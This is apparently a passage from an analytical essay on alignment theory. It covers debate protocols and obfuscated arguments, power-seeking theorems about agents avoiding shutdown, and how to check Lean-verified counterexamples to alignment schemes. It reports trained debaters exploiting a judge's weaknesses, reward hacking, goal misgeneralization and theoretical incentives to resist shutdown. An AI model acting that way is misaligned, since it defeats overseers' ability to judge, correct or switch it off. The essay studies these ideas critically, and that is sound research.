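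The theorem has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, using somewhat more computation than she does, who can hold her average payoff to about c/n, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and n is the length of the question. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn about 1/n against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, so that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities make only small changes in the probability of the conclusion.

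Without stability, an honest Alice can lose. Suppose all 1,000 of her steps are true and the conclusion depends on every one. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His probability for each step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but his claim implies that her true conclusion is certainly false. Barnes and Christiano had said that a judge can't tell such honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The new protocol can't distinguish them either, and rewards neither. This keeps the dishonest argument from winning, which is necessary for safety, but people also lose the use of correct arguments that a single mistake would overturn.

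Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that the technical work impressed her but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split questions into parts. I think she is right about the original hope. The theorem still establishes something new, because the 2018 protocol could reward a dishonest Alice and the 2025 protocol is safer even when its stability condition fails.

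Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability in two ways. Their main definition limits Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, while an appendix limits only his overall error on each. The difference matters when his errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion holds when at least two of three subclaims are true, and in fact all three are. If Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, he gives the conclusion a 2.8% chance of being false. If he instead thinks there is a 10% chance that all three are false and that otherwise all are true, his overall error on each is still 10%, but he now gives the conclusion a 10% chance of being false.

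The soundness proof also shows only that a good Bob exists and gives no way to find him, because it builds him with a procedure that needs the true answers, and those may take exponential computing power to work out. Bob's computation grows by a factor of at least 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so with ten subclaims it grows more than a millionfold.

### Evidence that fails together

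One way to make an argument stable is to support each step with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. With five pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time. The 2025 paper proves that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but warns that the protocol can't check for independence, so someone has to establish it by other means.

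The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out what happens if they are wrong. If all five pieces rely on the same faulty source, the vote fails 10% of the time, and adding a thousand more pieces from that source doesn't help. Checking pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because each still has the expected error rate. With a correlation of even 0.01 between errors, the average of any number of votes varies at least as much as the average of 100 independent votes.

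The post's author says that no specialist has checked the calculation, but it is elementary and correct. The theorem still holds because it assumes independence, but the result is more serious for the scheme. Stability in general affects only whether an honest prover can win, but if people get stability by voting on pieces of evidence that fail together, the debate can reward a wrong answer. A dishonest prover would also choose the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already named this limitation, so the example mainly shows how badly the vote can fail.

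### A limit on changing the rules

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 published papers support some conclusion, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, with a better than one in four chance of finding a false one. If she names only 50 papers, a single false example could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding one can be as low as one in 50.

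Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this. It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds it. Otherwise Bob samples a subclaim and the debate continues there. Over d levels he reaches a false final step with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions therefore catch a lie 95% of the time, although the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final steps.

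This removes two weaknesses of the 2025 protocol. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and Bob can use the structure of the argument to calculate how to sample, without knowing which subclaims are false or how Alice plays.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions. For example, if an argument has ten parts at each of three levels and all 1,000 steps must hold, ρ is 10 and ρ³ is 1,000. The honest debater and the judge then need at least 900 checks in total to be right 95% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit, because Bob makes the other checks before the judge makes one. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found by experiment are therefore a provable obstacle that new rules alone won't remove. A debater might still find a less fragile argument for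 the same conclusion.

A debate may be unnecessary when the argument is robust. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols in which a single AI system convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one kind of protocol works when errors in a small share of the human answers would not change the result. But it requires the whole computation to be fixed at the start, whereas debaters can construct an argument as they go.

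### From theorems to training

These theorems all concern what good players could do, but a real system has to learn to play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that learning should be central to the theory. Honest play also doesn't rule out every harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still disclose information that it shouldn't.

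In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover–estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The models did not become more truthful, but settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, not just to the models' size.

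The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The models were small, starting with one of about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger model, while in the theorem its objective is to minimize the prover's payoff. Their result shows that setting up the game is not enough to produce honest players. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions.

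Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train a stronger model on mathematics. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the judge without improving its answers, but accuracy levelled off below what training on known correct answers achieved. The researchers caution that persuasive errors may be much harder for a judge to spot where no answer is objectively right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every game's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

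## Power-seeking theorems and the systems they are applied to

Power-seeking theorems apply to many schemes at once, unlike the counterexamples to the off-switch game and to utility indifference, which each concern one. They describe what agents would do under most possible goals, so critics can use them against any scheme that leaves an AI system maximizing some reward. If most rewards favour staying switched on and keeping options open, the system will probably do both, whatever its designers wanted. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner, who led the best-known work on these theorems, cited his own theorem as a reason to think that maximizing an objective is the wrong frame for building safe AI.

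These theorems describe what most rewards lead to without identifying a specific one that leads to the bad behavior, so they are not counterexamples in the usual sense. Suppose designers claim that a robot trained on one particular reward will let people switch it off. To refute this, a critic has to show that this reward leads the robot to resist, which a theorem about most rewards doesn't do. The theorem does refute the more careless claim that a machine will resist shutdown only if somebody gives it a survival instinct. For a carefully chosen reward, the theorem is at most evidence that the robot will resist, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the real system resembles the agents in the theorem.

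### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in 2019 and broadened it considerably before publishing it in 2021. They work with finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with finitely many states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

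Suppose an agent can go to any of four end states, one of which is shutdown, and stays permanently in the one it reaches. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. With 100 end states, the probability would be 99/100.

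The theorem holds for any fixed set of rewards and doesn't need random draws. For example, the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it. The proof uses the fact that when shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another end state's makes the agent go to that state instead.

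The general result compares two sets of long-run behaviours that have no states in common. If relabelling the states turns one set into part of the other, the agent ends up in the larger set for most rearrangements. This condition is usually easy to check for shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. Another result holds however heavily the agent discounts the future, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which everything the agent could do after one action has a counterpart after the other.

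In the power-seeking theorems, the power of a state is roughly the best reward the agent can obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

### The vase and the one-way street

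An earlier version of the paper used the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, since breaking it reduces the available options. A critic replied in an online forum that a reward function indifferent to the vase gives no reason to avoid breaking it. The remaining reward functions cancel out, because exchanging "broken" and "intact" throughout a reward function that favours an intact vase produces one that favours a broken vase.

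Turner answered that an agent with an intact vase can do strictly more, including breaking it later. He had meant only that most agents won't break it immediately, and the published paper now includes the word "immediately". The critic thought that swapping "broken" and "intact" in the same way defeated the narrower claim too.

In an invented example, a robot carries a vase through a hallway to a kitchen and then stays there for good. It can smash the vase before entering the hallway or before entering the kitchen. The hallway and the kitchen each have one reward if the vase is intact and another if it is broken. These four rewards are drawn independently, and the robot values rewards in the distant future almost as much as immediate ones.

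- In half of cases the kitchen is worth more with an intact vase, so the robot never smashes it.
- In a quarter, the kitchen is worth more with a broken vase but the hallway with an intact one, so the robot waits.
- In the remaining quarter, both are worth more with a broken vase, and the robot smashes it at once.

Three quarters of these robots spare the vase at first, but half of them break it in the end. The critic's exchange shows that no majority preserves the vase in the end. The exchange doesn't work for the first step, because only a robot with an intact vase still has a choice to make.

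The vase example therefore refutes the informal claim that most goals protect the vase, but the formal proposition remains true. Adding "immediately" is a legitimate repair, but it weakens the claim considerably, since most agents could leave the vase alone now and many of them could still break it a moment later.

The same critic complained that the paper contained about 19 non-trivial definitions and no simple description of the environments it covered. The critic's example was a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has five parking places in a row, the last of which represents shutdown. At each place the car can stay for good or drive on, but it can never go back. Its power is greatest at the start because it can still reach all five places. But the best place is equally likely to be any of the five, so at the start the car drives on with probability 4/5 and gives up an option.

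Turner replied that the theorem concerns where the car ends up, and the car still avoids the last place with probability 4/5. The theorem doesn't compare staying with driving on at the start, because a car that waits first can still reach the later places, so the two sets of destinations overlap. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this condition better. The street example is a counterexample to the slogan that optimal agents always tend to take the more powerful position, but not to the theorem or the conclusion about shutdown.

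Randomness restricts the theorem further. Turner and colleagues use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps many end states within reach. The critic pointed out that if a ghost moves at random, the player can die for certain but can't be certain of reaching any other particular end state. The set of outcomes available by staying alive then contains no exact copy of the set available by dying. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the required symmetry. The objection shows that the published theorem doesn't cover this case, not that good players would walk into ghosts.

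### How the count depends on the description

The same critic raises a more damaging objection, that the result depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the state includes a log of every action the agent has chosen, and the log keeps recording even after shutdown. With two possible actions per step, there are 1,024 possible logs after ten steps. If one of the two actions available at the first step is shutdown, 512 logs begin with it and 512 don't. Rearranging rewards over these logs then gives no majority against shutdown, even though the machine is the same.

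Turner accepted that most goals over such logs favour nothing in particular. He replied that a log that keeps recording a destroyed agent's choices is unnatural, and that the goals people give agents have much more structure than an arbitrary preference among logs. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on knowing which goals are likely, and the count was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

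Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, exploits the same weakness in the opposite direction. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. In the example with four end states, replacing shutdown with 97 sheep-counting states gives a total of 100, and the best reward is in Dreamland for 97% of rearrangements of the rewards.

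If we accept this as a prediction, we have an easy way to make agents harmless, so the threat won't last. Someone might reply that a clever agent would recognize that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply, but anyone who makes it is no longer relying on the number of states, and so can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

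Dreamland succeeds as an objection to the count, though it is a poor safety measure and Thorstad doesn't offer it as one. If a result disappears or reverses under another reasonable formalization of the same machine, it reflects the formalization rather than the machine. The theorem remains true for every environment that meets its conditions, but the figure of 3/4 supports a prediction about a real agent only if there is independent reason to think that the four end states are four comparable alternatives under the agent's goals.

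### Systems that are not optimal

Nobody trains optimal policies for anything like the real world. In another forum exchange, a researcher told Turner that such a policy would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computation. The optimal arrangement of a human's neurons would probably include vast knowledge from birth, so we can't learn from it how actual humans behave. Turner compared his approach to a physicist treating a cow as a sphere, a simplification to correct later. The researcher answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon, and that studying them can leave people worse informed.

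*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to favour the first set, rearranging them makes it favour the second. If n different rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same new settings twice, then at least n times as many arrangements of the settings favour the second set as the first.

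In the Pac-Man example used to illustrate the power-seeking theorem, the player either dies or ends up with a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a player who maximizes utility survives in the other four. But the theorem also covers a player who picks an outcome at random, and one who reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1. It doesn't cover a player who always walks into the ghost, because no change of settings affects what that player does.

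In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, whether the theorem applies depends on how capable the training algorithm is. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward leads it elsewhere and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a better algorithm can either collect a key in the first room or leave and find a sword. If it stays for the key, the key must carry the larger reward, so swapping the two rewards sends it to the sword instead. At least half of the reward arrangements therefore favour leaving the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable, because people want methods they can apply to many different tasks.

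Whether most arrangements of rewards favour survival still depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose the player will die at the start of the game unless it climbs down a ladder, one of five possible actions. Four fifths of the ways to arrange rewards among the actions favour a fatal one, but most of the ways to arrange them among the places the player could later reach favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

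Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is a good answer to the objection about optimality. But it depends just as heavily as the original on counting arrangements, and it doesn't show that designers will choose a typical arrangement or that training will produce one. Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world.

Turner later became much more critical of the original work. In May 2023 he added a note to his forum post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly regretted how it had portrayed reward. During training, reward changes a network's internal connections, and the network may not end up with reward as its goal. In a comment on the old exchange, he conceded that the researcher had been right about optimal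 policies and that his own work had been far less useful because he hadn't listened.

He thinks the theorems still show something interesting about agents that have their own goals and plan for them using an internal model of the world. On this reading, the relevant arrangements are of the trained agent's internal goals, not of the rewards its designers wrote down. The theorems then need a premise about which internal goals training produces.

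### Which goals training produces

Designers don't choose rewards at random. A forum commenter gave the example of an agent that can stop at any one of a million steps, where each possible goal rewards stopping at exactly one of them. At step 436, more than 99.9% of these goals favour continuing, but a developer who wants the agent to stop there can simply reward stopping at that step.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls neglecting this effort "designer neutrality". He argues that a theorem describing what would happen if nobody used any judgment shows at most that designers should use judgment.

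Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, have the best reply to this objection. They argue that a reward may determine what an agent does in training without determining what it does elsewhere. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end. The agent's behaviour in training fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

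Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit the trained behaviour the training-compatible set, and assume that training picks one of them at random. In a new situation, the agent can then either shut down or go on to states it never saw in training. Training didn't fix the rewards of those states, so rearranging them gives other compatible goals. Shutdown gives its reward once, while the agent can return repeatedly to certain other states. If there are n of these and the agent is patient enough, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. With three such states, this is again 3/4.

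How patient the agent must be depends on the environment. If the agent arrives at a state on its second move and can return every third move after that, its discounted number of visits is γ/(1 − γ³), where γ is the discount factor. The proof requires this number to exceed 1, which it does when γ is above about 0.68.

They list their simplifying assumptions openly, and one of them, that no reward is negative, is important. Suppose an agent that keeps running would visit some state ten times, after discounting, and that the reward is −5 for shutdown and −1 for each visit. Shutting down gives a total of −5 and continuing gives −10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards changes the totals to −1 and −50, so it still shuts down. Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it finish sooner, and such an agent may choose to shut down.

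The proof also seems to need an assumption that they don't list. A compatible goal has to make the trained behaviour the best available. If the agent could have left the training environment for the new one, rearranging the rewards there might make leaving the better choice. For example, suppose that in training the agent always stays in a room worth 1 per step, although a door leads to the new situation, where it could shut down for a single reward of 3 or enter a loop worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 and leaving about 3.4, so the goal is compatible. If the rewards of shutdown and the loop are exchanged, the loop gives 3 per step and leaving is worth about 25. An agent with that goal would have gone through the door, so the new goal isn't compatible with the trained behaviour.

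This is a statement-only counterexample. We can exclude it by adding the assumption that the agent couldn't reach the new situation from the training one. CoinRun already meets that assumption because the researchers loaded a different level. But the example also matters in practice, because if an agent knew about a temptation within its reach during training and didn't take it, that is evidence about the agent's goals.

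Random choice from the compatible set is the assumption that most needs support, and the available experiments provide little. Thorstad (2026) describes two more cases like CoinRun. An agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake where keys were plentiful. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible and went on to destroy whole forests. All three experiments show that an agent can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. But in each case the mistaken goal was a simple stand-in closely related to the task. None of the agents behaved as if the rewards of unfamiliar states had been shuffled, so the experiments give reason to worry about unintended goals but don't support the fraction n/(n + 1).

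Thorstad also makes a more general objection to rearranging values, which he calls motivational inertness. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values favour a crime, the same 3/4 as in the shutdown example. Yet the number of possible crimes hardly affects whether he will commit one.

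The example shows that counting arrangements is not a way to estimate probabilities, but it is less convincing as reassurance about AI. Thorstad can rule out the exchanged values because he knows how people acquire their values and has a lifetime of evidence about his own. Part of the disagreement about AI is whether training instils values in a system as reliably.

He offers some evidence that it might. Language models understand moral reasons, so a superintelligent system needn't interpret an instruction as literally as a simple game-playing agent would. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. In his 2024 paper, he also complains that the theorems describe agents with little moral understanding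 or motivation, and that they treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for elementary models of reinforcement learning to describe.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it could recognize the wrong plan, but weak evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is about goals that guide action, and a model may describe the right choice without having such a goal.

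### From formal power to power over people

In the theorem, a state's power is the agent's average ability to achieve goals from that state. By this definition, an agent can seek power by keeping a vase intact or by taking over a country. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in this sense would disempower anyone else.

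Thorstad distinguishes several claims that people often conflate: that power may help an agent achieve many goals, that the agent may therefore pursue power, and that it may pursue power so far that its success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, supports the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

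Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. They argue that agents will avoid shutdown. That would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try to. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would also want to be in a good position to do so. Preserving options also isn't the same as disempowering people. He cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

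These points show that the theorem does not prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. A critic of a particular safety scheme may have to show much less. If the scheme depends on people being able to switch the system off, resistance to shutdown is already a failure, whatever else the system does. The critic's argument therefore doesn't need the step from resisting shutdown to world domination, and its weak points are the premises about trained systems and their goals.

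### Defences that assume less

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Thorstad's earlier paper and to Gallow. He drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards step by step, and instead considers an agent whose series of choices leads to a final outcome. Each strategy yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and doesn't make the agent indifferent to everything.

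If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk or loss to get there. Survival is usually such a position, at least approximately, because an agent that is still running can often get the results of being switched off by doing nothing.

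This version of the argument is not vulnerable to Dreamland, because it compares the actual outcomes on offer rather than relabelled copies of them, and an agent in Dreamland can't bring about the outcomes available outside it. But few real choices qualify, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also defines looser kinds of power that allow relabelling, but he proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of every such random agent.

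His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and face equal chances of the other three, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If it finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless, ruling out the worthless one is worth 1 and raising the probability of a perfect one is worth 5/6. If it values only one outcome, ruling out another is worth 1/3 and raising the probability of the one it values is worth 1/2. Which option gives the agent more power in the relevant sense therefore depends on how many outcomes satisfy it, which we don't know if we don't know its goals.

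The gaps in the ranking matter less when an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any utility maximizer would be tempted, unless it already expected a very good outcome or the attempt required giving up too much. In a world with many powerful actors, where bids for power are risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But among agents that want different things and won't defer to each other, at least some power is rivalrous.

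Tarsney's results let him answer the suspicion that the idea of convergent power-seeking holds only in a special kind of model, but not Thorstad's objection about training, because he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) does not rely on random goals. If achieving a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, shutting it down early makes it less successful at that goal. This follows from what the goal requires, so the paper does not have to count arrangements or defend a reward distribution. It concedes to Gallow that the argument yields "an incentive, not a prediction" unless the size of the loss is known.

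The concession matters because other considerations can outweigh the incentive. An agent might care more about obeying than about finishing, or take an order to stop as evidence that its plan is bad, as in the off-switch game. Designers whose scheme relies on such a consideration have to say what it is and why training will produce it. A critic can then look for a situation in which it doesn't outweigh the incentive, which would be a counterexample to their scheme in particular.

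## How to check a counterexample that an AI system supplies

Suppose an AI system reports a counterexample to the formal version of an alignment scheme and attaches a proof that Lean accepts. Finding out whether it refutes the scheme takes seven steps, and people should finish the first four before the search begins:

1. Fix the formal statement.
2. Prove small test facts about it.
3. Have someone who did not write it translate it back into plain language.
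4. Compare it with an independent formalization.
5. Run the proof checker on whatever the AI system returns.
6. Retell the witness as a concrete situation and ask the scheme's authors about it.
7. Repair the statement and search again.

Mathematicians already do much of this checking. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, listed four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean project. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? Only the first question is about meaning, and a Lean expert can usually answer it quickly for a theorem, but answering it for an alignment scheme is most of the work.

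### Before the search

People who choose the formal statement after seeing the witness can choose one that the witness happens to refute. Using a statement that predates the witness rules this out. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library that Google DeepMind maintains, which contains 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. The library already included the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced his counterexample, so people could check the counterexample against a statement written without it in mind.

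The record should include the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because an update can change what a statement means. Google DeepMind freezes numbered snapshots of its library and corrects mistakes only in the next snapshot.

If the prose allows several readings, someone has to choose one at this stage. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test in which AI systems try to prove or disprove 68 conjectures of the kind Erdős liked. When a problem was ambiguous, Bloom picked the question that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest one. Other mathematicians might have chosen differently, but nobody could later switch to whichever reading an AI system had settled.

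A frozen statement can still be wrong. When the library's maintainers audited 100 statements from one snapshot, they found that 14 were unfaithful, including four that were unprovable as written and three that were weaker than intended.

Test facts, of which the library has 2,144, catch many of these mistakes with little effort. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but required coefficient i to be odd for every natural number i. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Trying to prove that 1 + x qualifies would have revealed the mistake.

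Finding one example that satisfies a definition doesn't always show that the definition is right. Another definition gave a group polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements within n steps of the identity never exceeds Cnᵈ. At n = 0 that number is 1, while Cnᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. This forced d to be 0, so only finite groups qualified, which excluded the integers under addition, a standard example of polynomial growth. The contributors fixed the definition by requiring the bound only when n is greater than 0.

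For the approval scheme, useful test facts would include these:

- Some run contains an irreversible action that a person approved, so the rule has something to apply to.
- A run passes if the user understands a deletion and agrees to it beforehand.
- A run fails if the assistant deletes the photograph at step 12 and gets approval at step 40.
- A run fails if the assistant deletes the photograph while the approval field is blank.

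The third step, translating the statement back, works because a translator who has not seen the original prose has only the code to go on, whereas writers tend to read their own statements as what they meant. The mathematician Ben Green asks whether two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, must contain a pair of numbers, one from each set, whose sum is composite. The first Lean version in Google DeepMind's library covered every N from 1 upwards. If N = 1 and both sets are {1}, the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green left it implicit that N is large, and a translation beginning "for every N, including 1" would have shown that the Lean version lacked this condition.

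The translator has to read the definitions as well as the main statement. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A counterexample provides no such evidence. If the system had disproved the classification, which mathematicians have long accepted, the obvious explanation would have been an error in a definition.

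Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the Erdős test, took 50 of its 68 statements from Google DeepMind's library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts, that mistakes may remain, and that it is looking for further expert review. A back-translation would help, because a Lean expert could write it and Bloom, who knows the problems, could compare it with the originals.

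People also overstate what their own files prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that the site's owners checked the 26 Lean files behind their pages and found 13 plain-language statements that claimed more than the files proved.

AI models can do some of this reading. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match each phrase of a mathematical text to the corresponding Lean code and mark the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34% of the unfaithful ones. Its verdict is therefore a useful filter, but anyone who repairs only the defects it lists will often leave others in place. Asking the same model again helps little. On average across eight models, nearly two thirds of the defects were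 missed in all three attempts.

An independent formalization shows whether a result depends on one person's reading. Adamczewski and Bloom mention Erdős problem 741, part of which concerns the density of a set, the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts higher, that share may settle on one value or keep swinging between a higher and a lower value. An AI agent disproved the version that requires the share to settle and proved the version that uses the higher value. The version that uses the lower value is still open. Someone who had formalized only one of the two resolved versions would have announced a refutation or a proof, depending on which one they chose.

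If two formalizations differ, a prover can look for a case that satisfies one and violates the other, which shows people exactly what they have to decide. If the two are equivalent, any mistake must be in both, which is less likely when different people wrote them but still quite possible when the same model did.

### Checking what comes back

The proof checker catches invalid witnesses, but people can rely on it only if they know which statement it has checked. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean checked the main result" would have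 been wrong about roughly 13% of the results.

The remedy is to keep the fixed statement and its negation in a trusted file and to accept only a proof of one or the other. Epoch AI does this with the tool comparator, which also requires every definition the statement depends on to match the trusted version. Otherwise a submission could redefine "approved" while leaving the statement's wording unchanged.

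The Lean community used the same approach on the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function is zero. On November 20, 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of that, but the statement fits on one line. In words, for every complex number s:

> if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

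One way to check such a statement is to ask what would happen without each hypothesis. The zeta function is zero at −2, so if the statement didn't exclude negative even numbers, −2 would be a statement-only counterexample. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Lean has to assign it one, and excluding 1 ensures that the statement doesn't depend on the value assigned.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that this definition was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to his argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Community members then put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland's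 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the project matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

Checks on this scale need a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had compiled it, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reviewer who distrusts a developer may not want to borrow its computer, which is another reason to ask for a short witness.

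### From the witness back to the scheme

A proof can show that a counterexample exists without producing one. Erdős asked about sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4}. He wanted to know whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fraction works, but its proof doesn't show how large n has to be. Such a proof is enough to refute an exact conjecture. But the people who proposed an alignment scheme can't say whether they meant it to cover a run that nobody can describe, so people should ask for an explicit counterexample.

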